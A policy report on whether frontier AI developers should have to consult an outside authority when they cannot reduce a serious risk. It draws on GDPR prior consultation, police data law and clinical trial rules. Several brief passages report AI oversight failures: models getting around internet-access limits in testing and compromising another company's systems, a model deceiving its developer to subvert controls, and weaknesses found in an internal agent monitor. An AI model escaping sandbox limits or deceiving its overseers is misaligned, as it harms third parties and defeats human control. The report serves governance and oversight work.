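# Mandatory outside consultation when an AI developer cannot reduce a serious risk

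## What a duty to consult an outside authority consists of

An escalation duty binds an organisation to bring a matter to an outside authority, usually a regulator or another public agency, before going ahead if its own assessment finds a serious risk that would remain after its planned safeguards. Governments have used such duties where the people who run an activity tend to understand its hazards better than officials do. For instance, Article 36 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires an organisation to consult its data protection regulator about a high risk to people's data that it cannot reduce. Related rules exist for clinical trials and for research on dangerous pathogens. For AI, the open questions are whether developers of the most capable models should have such a duty, and what its text would have to contain for it to work.

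Suppose a company tests a new model and finds that it can guide a person with ordinary laboratory training through most of the steps of producing a dangerous pathogen. The company trains the model to refuse such requests, filters users' inputs and the model's outputs, and checks the identity of customers who work in biology. Its testers try again, and a few of their attempts still get past these safeguards. The company has no others to add, and its own staff judge the remaining risk serious.

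A company that cannot reduce a serious risk has four options. It can withhold the model. It can consult an authority, wait for the answer, and then decide for itself. It can seek approval and proceed only if the authority agrees. Or it can release the model and tell the authority at the same time or later. An escalation duty rules out only the last option. The company may still withhold the model without asking anyone, and if it refers the case, whether it is consulting or seeking approval depends on the power the law gives the authority.

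AI companies sometimes hold back models voluntarily. Axios, in *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), reported that Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from public use over safety concerns. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed a pause in the general release of new frontier models. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes the reason, which was that the company's misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models need. That case is easier than the imagined one because Anthropic expected to improve the filters and then release. Anthropic also made the decision itself and set its own timetable. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether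 developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". The pauses are evidence that one company was willing, whereas an escalation duty concerns what developers are required to do.

### Risk before safeguards and residual risk

Risk before safeguards is the harm to expect from a model if the company released it with no protection. Residual risk is the harm to expect once the planned safeguards, or mitigations, are counted. Suppose that 200 people a year would seriously try to get a model's help with a pathogen, and that an unprotected model would give useful help to 40 of them. Refusal training, filters and customer checks together stop 95 percent of those 40. The risk before safeguards is then 40 people helped, and the residual risk is 2. Few people would call 2 a serious number if the subject were credit card fraud, but it may well be serious when the pathogen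 could kill thousands.

The 2 is also less certain than the 40, because it depends on the company's estimate that its own safeguards are 95 percent effective. If they are 80 percent effective, eight people get help, and the residual risk is four times what the company recorded. Anyone who audits a finding that residual risk is acceptable is therefore largely auditing that estimate.

An organisation can conclude little from a figure for residual risk until someone has said how much risk is acceptable. In safety engineering, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), engineers usually identify hazards, assess, control and monitor the risk of each, and set an acceptable level of risk. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) explains that Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires a similar judgement for AI systems in sensitive uses such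 as hiring. The residual risk must be judged acceptable both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. Under an escalation duty, the organisation still makes that judgement, but if it concludes that the risk is still serious, it has to tell an outside authority and wait.

### Frontier models, safety frameworks and what the company knows

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Legislators often define the term by the computing power used in training, because it can be measured. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the threshold at more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took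 less computing power than that. A drafter who copied the Californian definition into an escalation duty would leave those models out. The Californian legislature foresaw this problem and required the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to change the definition.

An AI company's safety framework sets out publicly how the company assesses severe risks and what it will do about them. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, an independent organisation that evaluates frontier models, counted twelve companies with such a framework. Nine had set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Frameworks are typically built from if-then commitments, under which the company applies certain protections if tests show that a model has a certain dangerous capability. According to the *International AI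 Safety Report 2026* (2026), frameworks commonly require a capability test before mitigation and an analysis of residual risk after it.

The next step usually happens inside the company. Under one developer's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a leadership team can respond to a review of the residual risk by asking for more testing or information, requiring more mitigations, or approving the release. None of these options involves anyone outside the company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that no established mechanism exists for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. An escalation duty would fill that gap only where the developer itself has decided that the risk is not acceptable.

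A duty can reasonably rest on the company's own finding because the company usually knows most. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, describe an information deficit between industry and government. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that without some view into development, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. Outside evaluators narrow the gap only somewhat. As Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, most of them have tested models through an external interface, while much of the risk depends on how the developer uses and controls the model internally. Even when an evaluator has more access, the public may not see the evidence. METR could freely share its main conclusions in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration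 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, with the stated aim of withholding confidential information that could speed up other developers.

A duty to consult that applies only when the company itself finds a risk will not cover risks the company has missed. Even the company that knows most about a system can miss weaknesses in it. In March 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several weaknesses that Charnock and colleagues report were previously unknown.

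### Six parts of the duty

Anyone who drafts an escalation duty has to settle six things, and an auditor can take the same six to an existing text.

| Part | What the text has to settle | What happens if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which finding or event starts the duty, and who makes the finding | Nobody can show that the company should have come forward |
| Standstill | What the company may not do in the meantime: release, wider internal use, further training | The authority gives its view on a model that customers already have |
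| Recipient | Which body receives the case | The file lands with an office that cannot assess it or keep it secret |
| Deadline | How soon the company must refer the case, and how long the authority has to answer | The company refers late, or waits without end |
| Power of the recipient | Whether the authority may advise, set conditions or forbid | Each side can treat the decision as the other's |
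| Penalty for silence | What the company faces if it had the finding and told no one | Keeping quiet is the cheapest course |

The parts depend on one another, so a text can contain all six and still fail because they don't work together. If the authority has no deadline, the standstill works as a ban of unknown length. If it has one, the text also needs to say whether the company may proceed when the deadline passes without an answer. That rule determines whether an overworked agency approves or blocks models by doing nothing. The authority's power also affects how much the other parts matter. An authority with a veto, meaning a legal power to forbid the activity, can count a late or thin file against the company that sent it, while one that can only advise has to rely on the standstill and on the weight of its opinion.

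Kolt and colleagues list four qualities that a government body needs to receive safety information from developers: information security, technical competence, the resources and legal authority to respond, and independence. They were writing about reporting, where the main consequence of a weak recipient is that reports go unread. When a standstill is in force, a weak recipient also makes the company wait without any benefit from the consultation.

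SB 53 has no escalation duty, but it sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation for large developers that fail to report what the Act requires. The Act defines a large developer as one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The maximum penalty for one violation is therefore less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for even the smallest large developer. A penalty of that size would probably not persuade a company to make a referral if it expected the referral to delay it by weeks.

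### Incident reporting and licensing

Incident reporting differs from an escalation duty because it follows an event. California's SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Act lists four kinds of incident, and three of them require that harm has already happened. The fourth occurs when a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

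Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, consider this too late for some risks. They want a short list of incidents that call for escalation whether or not anyone has confirmed harm, much as World Health Organization rules require countries to report any case of smallpox. (They use "escalation" to mean passing an incident up for international coordination; this report uses the word differently.) Reports would come earlier under their proposal, but still only after something had happened in actual use. They note that a company's tests may reveal the danger before deployment, which is when an escalation duty is meant to apply.

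The imagined company with the pathogen problem has had no incident, so it has none to report. SB 53 still requires a large developer to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment before or when it releases a new frontier model, and to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use, by default every three months. The developer must also comply with its own safety framework. But if that framework allows the release, the Act doesn't require the company to wait for an official to read anything. It could publish the summary and release the model within the same hour, which would count as going ahead and reporting, one of the four courses.

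A licence requirement, by contrast, covers every case of an activity, whatever the company finds. Amodei proposed something close to this in June 2026, according to Axios in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He called for mandatory testing for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, with a government able to block dangerous models. It is debatable whether that counts as a licence, but a company could not avoid the test by concluding that its own model was safe.

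Licensing depends much less on the company's candour than an escalation duty does, but it requires a review of every model, including harmless ones. Under an escalation duty, the authority spends time only on cases that a company has itself flagged as serious. This duty costs far less to run, but the authority has nothing to do if no company flags anything. The two can coexist, and a legislature that doubts its agency's capacity might reasonably begin with escalation.

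### Two difficulties

The developer that decides whether a risk is serious also bears the consequences of that finding. Anthropic delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks in late 2026, a step separate from the pause in releases and not a response to any incident. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that such a delay is "very substantial" when American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". Under an escalation duty, staff would impose a delay of that kind on their own employer by writing "serious" rather than "moderate" in a risk assessment. This could influence even honest staff, because assessments can depend on uncertain estimates. In the invented example above, the gap between two people helped and eight came from a disagreement about one percentage.

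*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) finds the same weakness in a proposed duty on governments to give notice of offensive military uses of AI. The duty applies only once the state itself determines that a use qualifies, so an executive can avoid giving notice by never making that determination. The paper concludes that no change within the notification requirement can fix this. The same reasoning applies to companies, although they are more exposed to outside scrutiny than a defence ministry is. SB 53 protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the authorities, and some developers now have outside evaluators working inside the company. Either group can contradict a finding that suits the company, provided that the law gives their contradiction some effect.

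The other difficulty concerns logic more than incentives. If a risk is too serious to accept, the obvious response is to stop, and it is unclear why the company should consult anyone. In most of the published frameworks that METR surveyed, companies already promise to halt in some such cases. A duty to consult could weaken that promise. A company that would have held the model back might instead submit a file, wait out the deadline and release the model with a letter from an official, making it harder to tell who was responsible for the decision.

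That objection has more force against a duty that replaces stopping than against one that adds to it, because keeping a model from customers does not end the risk. The model could still be stolen, and the company may keep using it in its own research. In 2026, OpenAI's models got around limits on internet access during internal testing and compromised the production systems of another company, Hugging Face. Charnock and colleagues cite this episode as a reason for closer outside scrutiny. A competitor may also be a few months from the same capability without having noticed the danger. A company that stops without telling the authority leaves it unaware of these risks.

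## Data protection: consulting the regulator about remaining high risk

The European Union has applied an escalation duty across most of its economy since 25 May 2018, when the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect. The duty binds hospitals and shops as well as social media companies, and it starts from the organisation's own assessment, as a duty on AI developers probably would. Articles 35 and 36 of the GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), set out the procedure. The United Kingdom kept both articles in its own version after leaving the Union, and British records show how some organisations have handled them.

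### From the impact assessment to the regulator's answer

The GDPR places the duty on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A controller that plans a use likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms must first carry out a data protection impact assessment. Three cases always need one: automated evaluation of people that is used to make decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, large-scale use of sensitive data or criminal records, and large-scale systematic monitoring of public places. National regulators publish lists of further cases. The *Guidelines on Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2017, usually cited as WP 248) from the Article 29 Working Party, a group of European regulators, add nine criteria for identifying other cases and recommend an assessment whenever a controller is in doubt.

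The assessment must describe the planned use, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to the people concerned, and set out measures to address those risks. If the controller has a data protection officer, an expert who independently monitors its compliance, it must ask for the officer's advice. WP 248 treats a risk as an event with consequences, estimated by severity and likelihood. It considers risks from the viewpoint of the people whose data the controller holds, whereas information security teams tend to assess risks to their own organisation.

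WP 248 gives the example of personal data stored on laptops. Full disk encryption, careful key management, access controls and secured backups may reduce the risk to an acceptable level. If the controller judges that they do, it can proceed without consulting the regulator, but it must consult if it can't find enough measures. The guidelines describe two kinds of unacceptable residual risk. One is a consequence that people might not recover from, such as a leak that puts someone's life in danger. The other is a harm, not necessarily a catastrophic one, that seems bound to happen, for instance because a well-known software vulnerability remains unpatched.

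A controller requesting consultation under Article 36 must submit the full impact assessment and any other information the regulator asks for. It must also explain the purposes and means of the processing, the safeguards, and how responsibilities are divided among the organisations involved. The Greek regulator, HDPA, further asks why no available measure can reduce the risk to an acceptable level and why the processing is necessary despite the risk. An AI authority would need both explanations from a developer. To give the second, the company would have to argue for releasing the model, whereas a risk assessment alone might only describe the danger.

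The regulator has up to eight weeks from receiving the request to respond, and can add six for a complex case if it tells the controller within the first month and gives reasons. It can also suspend the period while it waits for information it has requested, so a controller that takes three weeks to answer a question could wait seventeen weeks in total. The British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, first decides within ten days whether to accept the case for consultation. Ireland's regulator, the Data Protection Commission, invites controllers to warn it in advance, and suggests in *Prior Consultation* that this may shorten its response. Early warning would suit AI developers, who often know months ahead that a model is coming.

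The regulator is required to give the controller written advice only if it thinks the processing would infringe the GDPR, in particular because the controller has not sufficiently identified or reduced the risk. It may also use its other powers. The ICO lists the possible outcomes as permission to proceed, advice on further mitigations, a formal warning, or a limitation or ban. A controller can appeal to a tribunal against a limitation or ban, but can challenge a warning only through judicial review. The regulator can therefore block the processing after a consultation, although it could use the same power against a controller that never consulted.

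In all these outcomes, the regulator decides whether the processing would be lawful. It can test the plan against a long regulation with rules on necessity, security, transfers abroad and much else. An authority consulted about a dangerous AI model would have no comparable body of rules unless the law requiring the consultation supplied one. Without a standard for acceptable risk, its advice would depend largely on the judgement of whichever officials read the file.

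### What happens if the regulator does not answer

A regulator's failure to respond in time does not count as approval or refusal. According to Recital 94 of the GDPR, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, the regulator can still intervene later, including by prohibiting the processing. The regulator owes advice only where it suspects an infringement, so a controller that hears nothing cannot tell whether officials found no problem or never reviewed the request.

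Article 36 also leaves the standstill unclear. It requires the controller to consult "prior to processing", but does not expressly require it to wait for the answer, nor does it expressly allow it to start once the period has run out. Regulators have partly filled the gap. The ICO tells controllers that they cannot go ahead until they have consulted it, and promises that its written response will make clear what they may and may not do. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises the EU's own institutions, advises them to apply early enough to receive its opinion and act on it before the planned start. The EDPS's *Policy on Consultations and Authorisations in the Field of Supervision and Enforcement* (2020) also notes that under the institutions' previous regulation, a lack of reply to a prior check did imply approval. If an AI law leaves the point open, a frontier developer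 with a finished model and a close competitor will assume it may proceed without waiting for an answer.

A controller that fails to consult when it should can be fined up to €10 million or 2 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. This is the lower of the GDPR's two tiers of fines, but for a company with a turnover of €20 billion the maximum is €400 million. The maximum for a violation of California's SB 53 is $1 million. The GDPR applies the same tier to controllers that carry out no assessment. A controller that skips the assessment therefore faces no higher maximum than one that finds a high risk but doesn't consult the regulator, and whose assessment is then evidence against it.

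The UK still requires controllers to consult the regulator about high risks they cannot reduce, according to ICO guidance which notes that the data protection provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 are in force. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The wording of Articles 35 and 36 dates from 2016, so anyone who borrows it should first check it against the current text.

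### High risk before or after safeguards

Article 36(1) contains a drafting problem that an AI law could easily repeat. It requires consultation where the assessment indicates that the risk would be high "in the absence of measures taken by the controller" to reduce it. These words most naturally describe the risk before safeguards. But Article 35 requires an assessment only where a high risk is likely, so on this reading almost every controller that had to carry out an assessment would also have to consult the regulator and wait for its response, including the company with the encrypted laptops.

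Recitals 84 and 94 point to residual risk instead. Recital 94 repeats the reference to a high risk in the absence of safeguards, but adds the condition that the controller must believe it cannot reduce the risk "by reasonable means in terms of available technologies and costs of implementation". WP 248, the ICO and the Irish Data Protection Commission follow the recitals. Because Recital 94 mentions cost, a controller may consult the regulator about a risk that it could reduce only at a cost it considers unreasonable, though the regulator may disagree with that judgment.

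Suppose 1,000 controllers carry out compulsory assessments in a year and 950 of them reduce the risk to an acceptable level. All 1,000 must consult the regulator on the literal reading, but only the remaining 50 must do so on the residual reading. The GDPR's history makes it unlikely that legislators wanted all 1,000 to consult. According to recital 89, the 1995 directive that preceded the GDPR required organisations to notify regulators of their data processing in general, which created a burden but did not always improve protection. The GDPR abolished that requirement to concentrate on high-risk processing. Sending regulators every assessment, including those with effective safeguards, would have brought back part of the old system.

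The literal reading does have the advantage of not relying on the controller's opinion of its own safeguards. Under the residual reading, a controller that overrates its encryption never has to show anyone its assessment. This weakness would be more serious for AI, because developers understand the reliability of refusal training much less well than engineers understand that of disk encryption.

The EU's 2018 data protection regulation for its own institutions put the recital's condition into the operative text. Article 40 requires consultation if the risk would be high without safeguards and the controller believes it cannot reduce the risk by reasonable means. The controller must also ask its data protection officer whether consultation is necessary. The EDPS describes the trigger a little more broadly, as covering institutions that are "unsure" whether their controls are sufficient, even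 if they have not concluded that the risk remains high. An AI law should state the condition about remaining risk explicitly, as Article 40 does, and should also specify whether doubt is enough to require consultation.

### Snap's chatbot

The choice between the two readings mattered to Snap, which makes the messaging app Snapchat. On 27 February 2023, three days after completing its first impact assessment, Snap launched My AI, a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology, for paying subscribers. It opened the chatbot to all British users on 19 April. According to the ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024), Snap rated the overall risk to users aged 13 to 17 as "high" in that assessment and three later versions. In the safeguards section of the form, it also marked the residual risk as "high" and recorded it as "accepted". Snap did not consult the regulator.

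The ICO found the ratings only because it asked for the documents. Snap had requested a meeting in March, which took place the day after the full British launch. When officials later asked informally for the assessment, Snap preferred not to share what it called a "live document". The Information Commissioner, who heads the ICO, then issued a formal notice, and by 5 June he had all four versions unredacted. In October he provisionally found that Snap had infringed both articles. He proposed to order the company to stop processing British users' data for My AI until he confirmed that it had a compliant assessment.

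Snap replied that it had written "high" by mistake. In a signed witness statement, a senior executive described meetings between 22 and 24 February at which Snap had decided that its safeguards dealt with all the high risks. Snap said the team should have recorded the risk to teenagers as medium, but had copied the error into each new version without noticing. The Commissioner found Snap's account somewhat inconsistent and thought it odd that a process Snap called rigorous had repeated such an important error four times, but he accepted the explanation. In May 2024, almost fifteen months after the first launch, he concluded that Snap had not infringed Article 36. By then Snap had written a fifth, much more detailed assessment, which recorded no high residual risk and met the requirements of Article 35.

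On the literal reading, Snap would have had to consult the regulator regardless of the mistake, because by its own account the risks had been high until safeguards reduced them. On the residual reading, the case depended on a single entry in a table and on whether Snap had meant it.

The Commissioner also looked beyond the written assessments to what Snap had actually concluded. Article 36(1) refers to what the assessment "indicates", and four assessments in a row had indicated a high residual risk. His approach was fair to a company that may well have made an honest mistake, but it means that a witness statement can undo a written finding months later. An AI law could prevent this by making the written rating decisive. A company that recorded a serious residual risk would then have to refer the model or correct the record, with reasons, before release.

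### Police data and prior authorisation

The EU has a separate law for police and other criminal justice bodies, the Law Enforcement Directive, and its Article 28 adds a second trigger for consultation. *CHAPTER IV Controller and processor* of the directive requires a police force to consult the regulator if its assessment finds a high risk, or if the type of processing itself involves a high risk, particularly where it uses new technology. Regulators may also list operations that require consultation. A force that planned to use a listed technology would then have to consult even if its own assessment found no high risk. The article is narrower than the GDPR in one respect, since it covers only data that will form part of a new filing system. A risky new use of an existing database may therefore fall outside it.

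The British version left out the second trigger. Section 65 of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, as enacted, requires consultation only where the force's own impact assessment indicates a high risk.

Article 36(5) of the GDPR goes furthest, letting member states require controllers to obtain prior authorisation for tasks they perform in the public interest, including in social protection and public health. For those tasks, a state can replace the escalation duty with a requirement close to a licence. Ireland has a milder rule that lets its government make consultation compulsory for particular types of processing, whatever the controller has found.

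| Rule | Who must consult | What starts the duty | Time for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 36(1) | Controllers in general | An assessment that finds high residual risk, as regulators read it | 8 weeks, plus 6 |
| GDPR, Article 36(5) | Controllers with public-interest tasks, if national law requires it | A task that national law specifies | The paragraph sets no period |
| Law Enforcement Directive, Article 28 | Police and other criminal justice bodies | The assessment, or a high-risk type of processing, for new filing systems | 6 weeks, plus a month |
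| UK Data Protection Act 2018, section 65 | British law enforcement bodies | The assessment only, for new filing systems | 6 weeks, plus a month |
| EU institutions' regulation, Article 40 | EU institutions | A high risk that the institution believes it cannot reasonably reduce, or a case on a Commission list | 8 weeks, plus 6 |

### Police Scotland's evidence system

Police Scotland's use of a cloud system shows why the missing trigger matters. The system, the Digital Evidence Sharing Capability, is a Scottish government service for sharing criminal evidence. The body-camera company Axon supplies it, and it runs on Microsoft's cloud. The Scottish Police Authority, which oversees the force, carried out an impact assessment of the system. Computer Weekly's *Scottish police tech piloted despite major data protection issues* quotes the assessment's finding that transfers to cloud providers overseas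 "would not be legal". The assessment also listed other unresolved high risks, including access by the US government.

In an email quoted by Computer Weekly, ICO officials noted that a pilot with real personal data would begin on 24 January 2023 and that Police Scotland was "assured as the controller" that it met its obligations. They warned that any high residual risk would require consultation under section 65: "You cannot go ahead with the processing until you have consulted us." The pilot went ahead without a formal consultation. Computer Weekly later reported, from documents released under freedom of information law, that nearly three months into the pilot the ICO was still asking how serious the risks were and why the force had not consulted.

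Police Scotland said that its assessment before the pilot had identified high risks, but that suitable mitigations were in place and it had been in regular contact with the ICO for guidance. It also said that it had considered making a section 65 request, and that it regarded a global cloud provider as the only practical solution.

If the mitigations were sufficient, the force had no duty to consult. But the body that oversees it had examined the same system and found unresolved high risks. Section 65 provides no way to settle this disagreement, because the duty depends on the controller's own assessment. Under the directive's second trigger, the ICO could at least have argued that moving a country's criminal evidence to a foreign-owned cloud was a high-risk type of processing, whatever the force thought of its safeguards.

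The regular contact with the ICO did not replace a consultation. In one email, published by the Scottish Police Authority, ICO officials gave an "initial view only", warned that their formal view might differ, and said that the partners must be assured of their own compliance. Such informal advice sets no deadline for either side and does not delay the launch. AI developers already talk to government institutes about their models, and a law that counted those conversations as consultation would have the same defects.

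Two years later the Scottish Police Authority did use the procedure, for a plan to move much of its own and Police Scotland's data processing to Microsoft 365. It submitted its assessment on 3 April 2025, and the ICO replied six weeks later in a letter dated 15 May, *DPIA* (2025). In the assessment, the authority reported high residual risks from the American CLOUD Act, which lets US authorities demand data that American companies hold abroad, and from a lack of safeguards for data processed outside the United Kingdom. It also reported that it could not determine whether the system complied with the law on police data. The ICO accepted the case for consultation.

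The authority treated its inability to establish that the system was lawful as a high residual risk, even though it had not shown that the system was unlawful. A developer that cannot rule out a dangerous capability is in much the same position, and an AI law could say expressly that this inability triggers the duty to consult.

### How often controllers consult

Very few British controllers have consulted the ICO under the general duty. In answer to a freedom of information request, the ICO (2023) said that it had received 4 impact assessments under Article 36(1) in 2018/19, 3 in 2019/20, 10 in 2020/21, 4 in 2021/22, 6 in 2022/23, and 3 in 2023/24 up to the middle of October. The total is 30 in almost five and a half years, or fewer than six a year. In an earlier reply, the ICO (2023) said that it had dealt with 4 consultations in 2022/23. This may be compatible with the 6 assessments received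 that year, since the ICO does not accept every assessment it receives.

These figures cover one country and leave out police consultations under section 65. Regulators elsewhere may hear from controllers more often. There is also no reliable total of assessments to compare with the 30, because controllers don't have to publish their assessments and must send one to the regulator only when they consult it or when it asks. If British controllers completed 1,000 assessments a year, an invented figure that is probably far too low, about 6 in every 1,000 would have led to a consultation.

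The most innocent explanation is that controllers do reduce their risks. Most face familiar problems with known solutions, as in the laptop example, and some will change or abandon a plan they can't make safe. This is how the duty should work, and it probably explains the great majority of assessments that never reach the ICO.

It seems unlikely to account for all of them. Controllers have the same reason as AI developers to keep a rating low, and the regulator can ban their plans as well as delay them. Neither Snap nor Police Scotland consulted the regulator, and both maintained that their safeguards had reduced the risk enough. Two cases that attracted the regulator's attention cannot show how common this is, and neither proves that anyone kept a rating low on purpose.

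It is harder to tell whether ignorance of the duty explains failures to consult. If Snap's account is right, its staff kept a "high" residual risk rating through four versions of a form without anyone asking whether they had to consult the regulator. This suggests that they did not connect the rating with a legal consequence. Ignorance cannot explain Police Scotland's decision, because the ICO had told the force about the duty in writing.

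A regulator could learn more by calling in a random sample of completed assessments and rating the residual risks itself. If its ratings were often higher than the controllers', then controllers rating their own risks too low would partly explain the low number of consultations. This would take a lot of work with thousands of controllers. It would be much easier for frontier AI, since METR found only twelve companies with a published safety framework, and an authority could read all their assessments.

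Outsiders can learn little from the consultations that do take place. The ICO refused to name the assessments it had received or to release its replies, because its staff commit a criminal offence if they disclose such information without lawful authority. In 2025 it again withheld information when someone asked for the assessments that controllers had submitted since 2019 (ICO, *IC-389613-Y3P2*, 2025). The reply about Microsoft 365 is public because the Scottish Police Authority released it. The EDPS, by contrast, publishes its replies as a rule, after removing details that could compromise security. Other institutions can use those replies as precedents, while a British controller with the same problem has to start again. An AI authority would have more to remove, but it could still publish the type of risk, the conditions it set and its reasons.

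## Clinical trials: stopping, reporting and referring upward

Drug regulators see nearly every trial of an unapproved drug before it starts, so they depend less than data protection regulators on organisations coming forward. In the United States, a company must send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) an application, known as an IND, with its plan for the trial and what it knows about the drug. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), the application takes effect 30 days after FDA receives it, or earlier if FDA agrees, unless FDA orders a hold. The company then has general permission to run the trial, although nobody yet knows how people will react to the drug. Further duties begin when a risk appears.

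The company must stop a dangerous trial and report serious reactions. A separate rule for studies in children lets a local ethics committee send federal officials a study it has no power to approve. This referral is the closest thing in trial law to an escalation duty.

### Who watches a trial

The sponsor, usually a drug company, starts the trial and answers to the regulator for it. Investigators, the doctors who run the trial at each site, see the participants and give them the drug. An ethics committee, which American law calls an institutional review board (IRB), must approve the trial before it begins and can withdraw its approval later. The regulator can suspend or end the trial.

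Many large trials have a data monitoring committee of outside doctors and statisticians. In a blinded trial, the participants and their doctors don't know who is getting the drug and who is getting a placebo, and the sponsor's staff usually don't know either. If 12 people have died on the drug and 3 on the placebo, each doctor may have seen only one death and thought little of it. The committee periodically reviews the results for each group, so it can notice the difference and recommend that the sponsor change or stop the trial, though the sponsor makes the final decision. US regulations require such a committee only for certain emergency research on patients who can't consent, but the FDA recommends one for many other trials.

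### Stopping the trial

The duty to stop is in paragraph (d) of the eCFR's *§ 312.56 Review of ongoing investigations* (the eCFR is the US government's online copy of its regulations). A sponsor that determines that its drug presents "an unreasonable and significant risk to subjects" must discontinue the trials that present the risk as soon as possible, and within five working days at the latest. It must also notify FDA, all the IRBs and every investigator who has ever taken part, deal with the remaining stocks of the drug, and send FDA a full report of its actions.

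FDA will confer with a sponsor that asks whether it needs to stop. But once the sponsor decides the risk is unreasonable, the paragraph provides no way for it to continue with official approval. This addresses the worry that a duty to consult would weaken a company's promise to halt. An AI law could likewise require a developer to stop when it judges a risk unacceptable and to consult when it is unsure.

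The five-day deadline runs from the determination that the trial "should be discontinued", which may come later than the finding about the risk. If a sponsor's safety staff conclude on the 2nd of the month that the risk is unreasonable, but its executives don't agree to stop until the 20th, the sponsor could argue that its five days began on the 20th. A drafter can avoid this argument by counting from the first written finding of unreasonable risk.

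FDA, as well as the sponsor, can act on such a finding. The eCFR lets the agency propose to terminate an IND during Phase 1, the first tests in people, on almost the same ground, an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury. A sponsor therefore gains less by avoiding the finding than it would under a rule like the British one for police data, where the duty depends on the organisation's own assessment.

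### Reporting serious reactions

Most bad news in a trial is nowhere near serious enough to justify stopping it. eCFR's *§ 312.32 IND safety reporting* requires the sponsor to tell FDA and all participating investigators about any suspected reaction to the drug that is both serious and unexpected. Serious reactions include death, immediate danger to life, hospitalisation, lasting incapacity and birth defects. A reaction is unexpected if the investigator's brochure, the sponsor's summary of what it knows about the drug, does not list it at the severity or in the detail observed. If the brochure mentions only raised liver enzymes, a case of liver necrosis is unexpected.

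Under the rule, a reaction does not count as expected if the brochure mentions it only as typical of that class of drug. Otherwise sponsors, who write their own brochures, might use vague wording to make every reaction expected. Without a similar provision, an AI developer could write in a model's documentation that large models may help with biology, and then treat every later test result as expected.

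To report an event, the sponsor needs some evidence that the drug caused it. One case is enough if the event is rare and strongly associated with drugs, as some allergic swellings are. If the event is common among people with the disease, the sponsor has to compare how often it occurs with and without the drug. The reporting duty also covers animal and laboratory findings that suggest a significant risk to people, even when somebody else did the research.

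The rule sets two deadlines with different starting points. For most reports, the sponsor has 15 calendar days from the day it determines that the information qualifies for reporting. For an unexpected reaction that is fatal or life-threatening, it has 7 days from the day it first receives the information. Suppose that news of an unexpected reaction arrives on 1 March and the sponsor takes 20 days to decide that it qualifies. The report is due on 5 April. If the reaction was fatal, the report is due on 8 March, before the sponsor has made its decision. The rule also tells sponsors to review safety information promptly, but an auditor can check a date much more easily than promptness. For the gravest AI risks, the period should run from the day the company receives the test result.

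A sponsor that files a report does not admit that its drug caused the harm, and the rule expressly allows it to deny this. An AI company would also worry about its reports being treated as admissions, because after an accident lawyers would want to see any file in which it had described a serious residual risk. A no-admission clause would not keep the file out of court, but it would give the company one less reason to call a serious risk "moderate".

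Too many reports can be nearly as unhelpful as too few. *Special committee looks at subject protections* (2003) quotes Ernest Prentice, who chaired a federal advisory committee on research, as saying that some institutions received more than 11,000 adverse event reports a year. The IRBs that had to read these reports often lacked the data to judge any of them. Prentice suggested that data monitoring committees could decide which reports the IRBs needed to see.

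Unless the sponsor, an IRB or FDA intervenes, the trial continues and participants keep taking the drug while FDA reads the report.

### Clinical holds and urgent safety measures

FDA can delay a proposed trial or suspend one under way by issuing a clinical hold under 21 CFR 312.42. During a full hold, nobody new may receive the drug, and people already taking it must stop unless FDA lets them continue for their own safety. In Phase 1, the grounds for a hold include an unreasonable and significant risk, unqualified investigators and a misleading brochure. FDA may also impose a hold if the sponsor has supplied too little information to assess the risk, so it doesn't have to prove that the drug is dangerous. FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* explains that an unlisted fault, such as poor manufacturing controls, can still justify a hold if it creates an unreasonable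 and significant risk.

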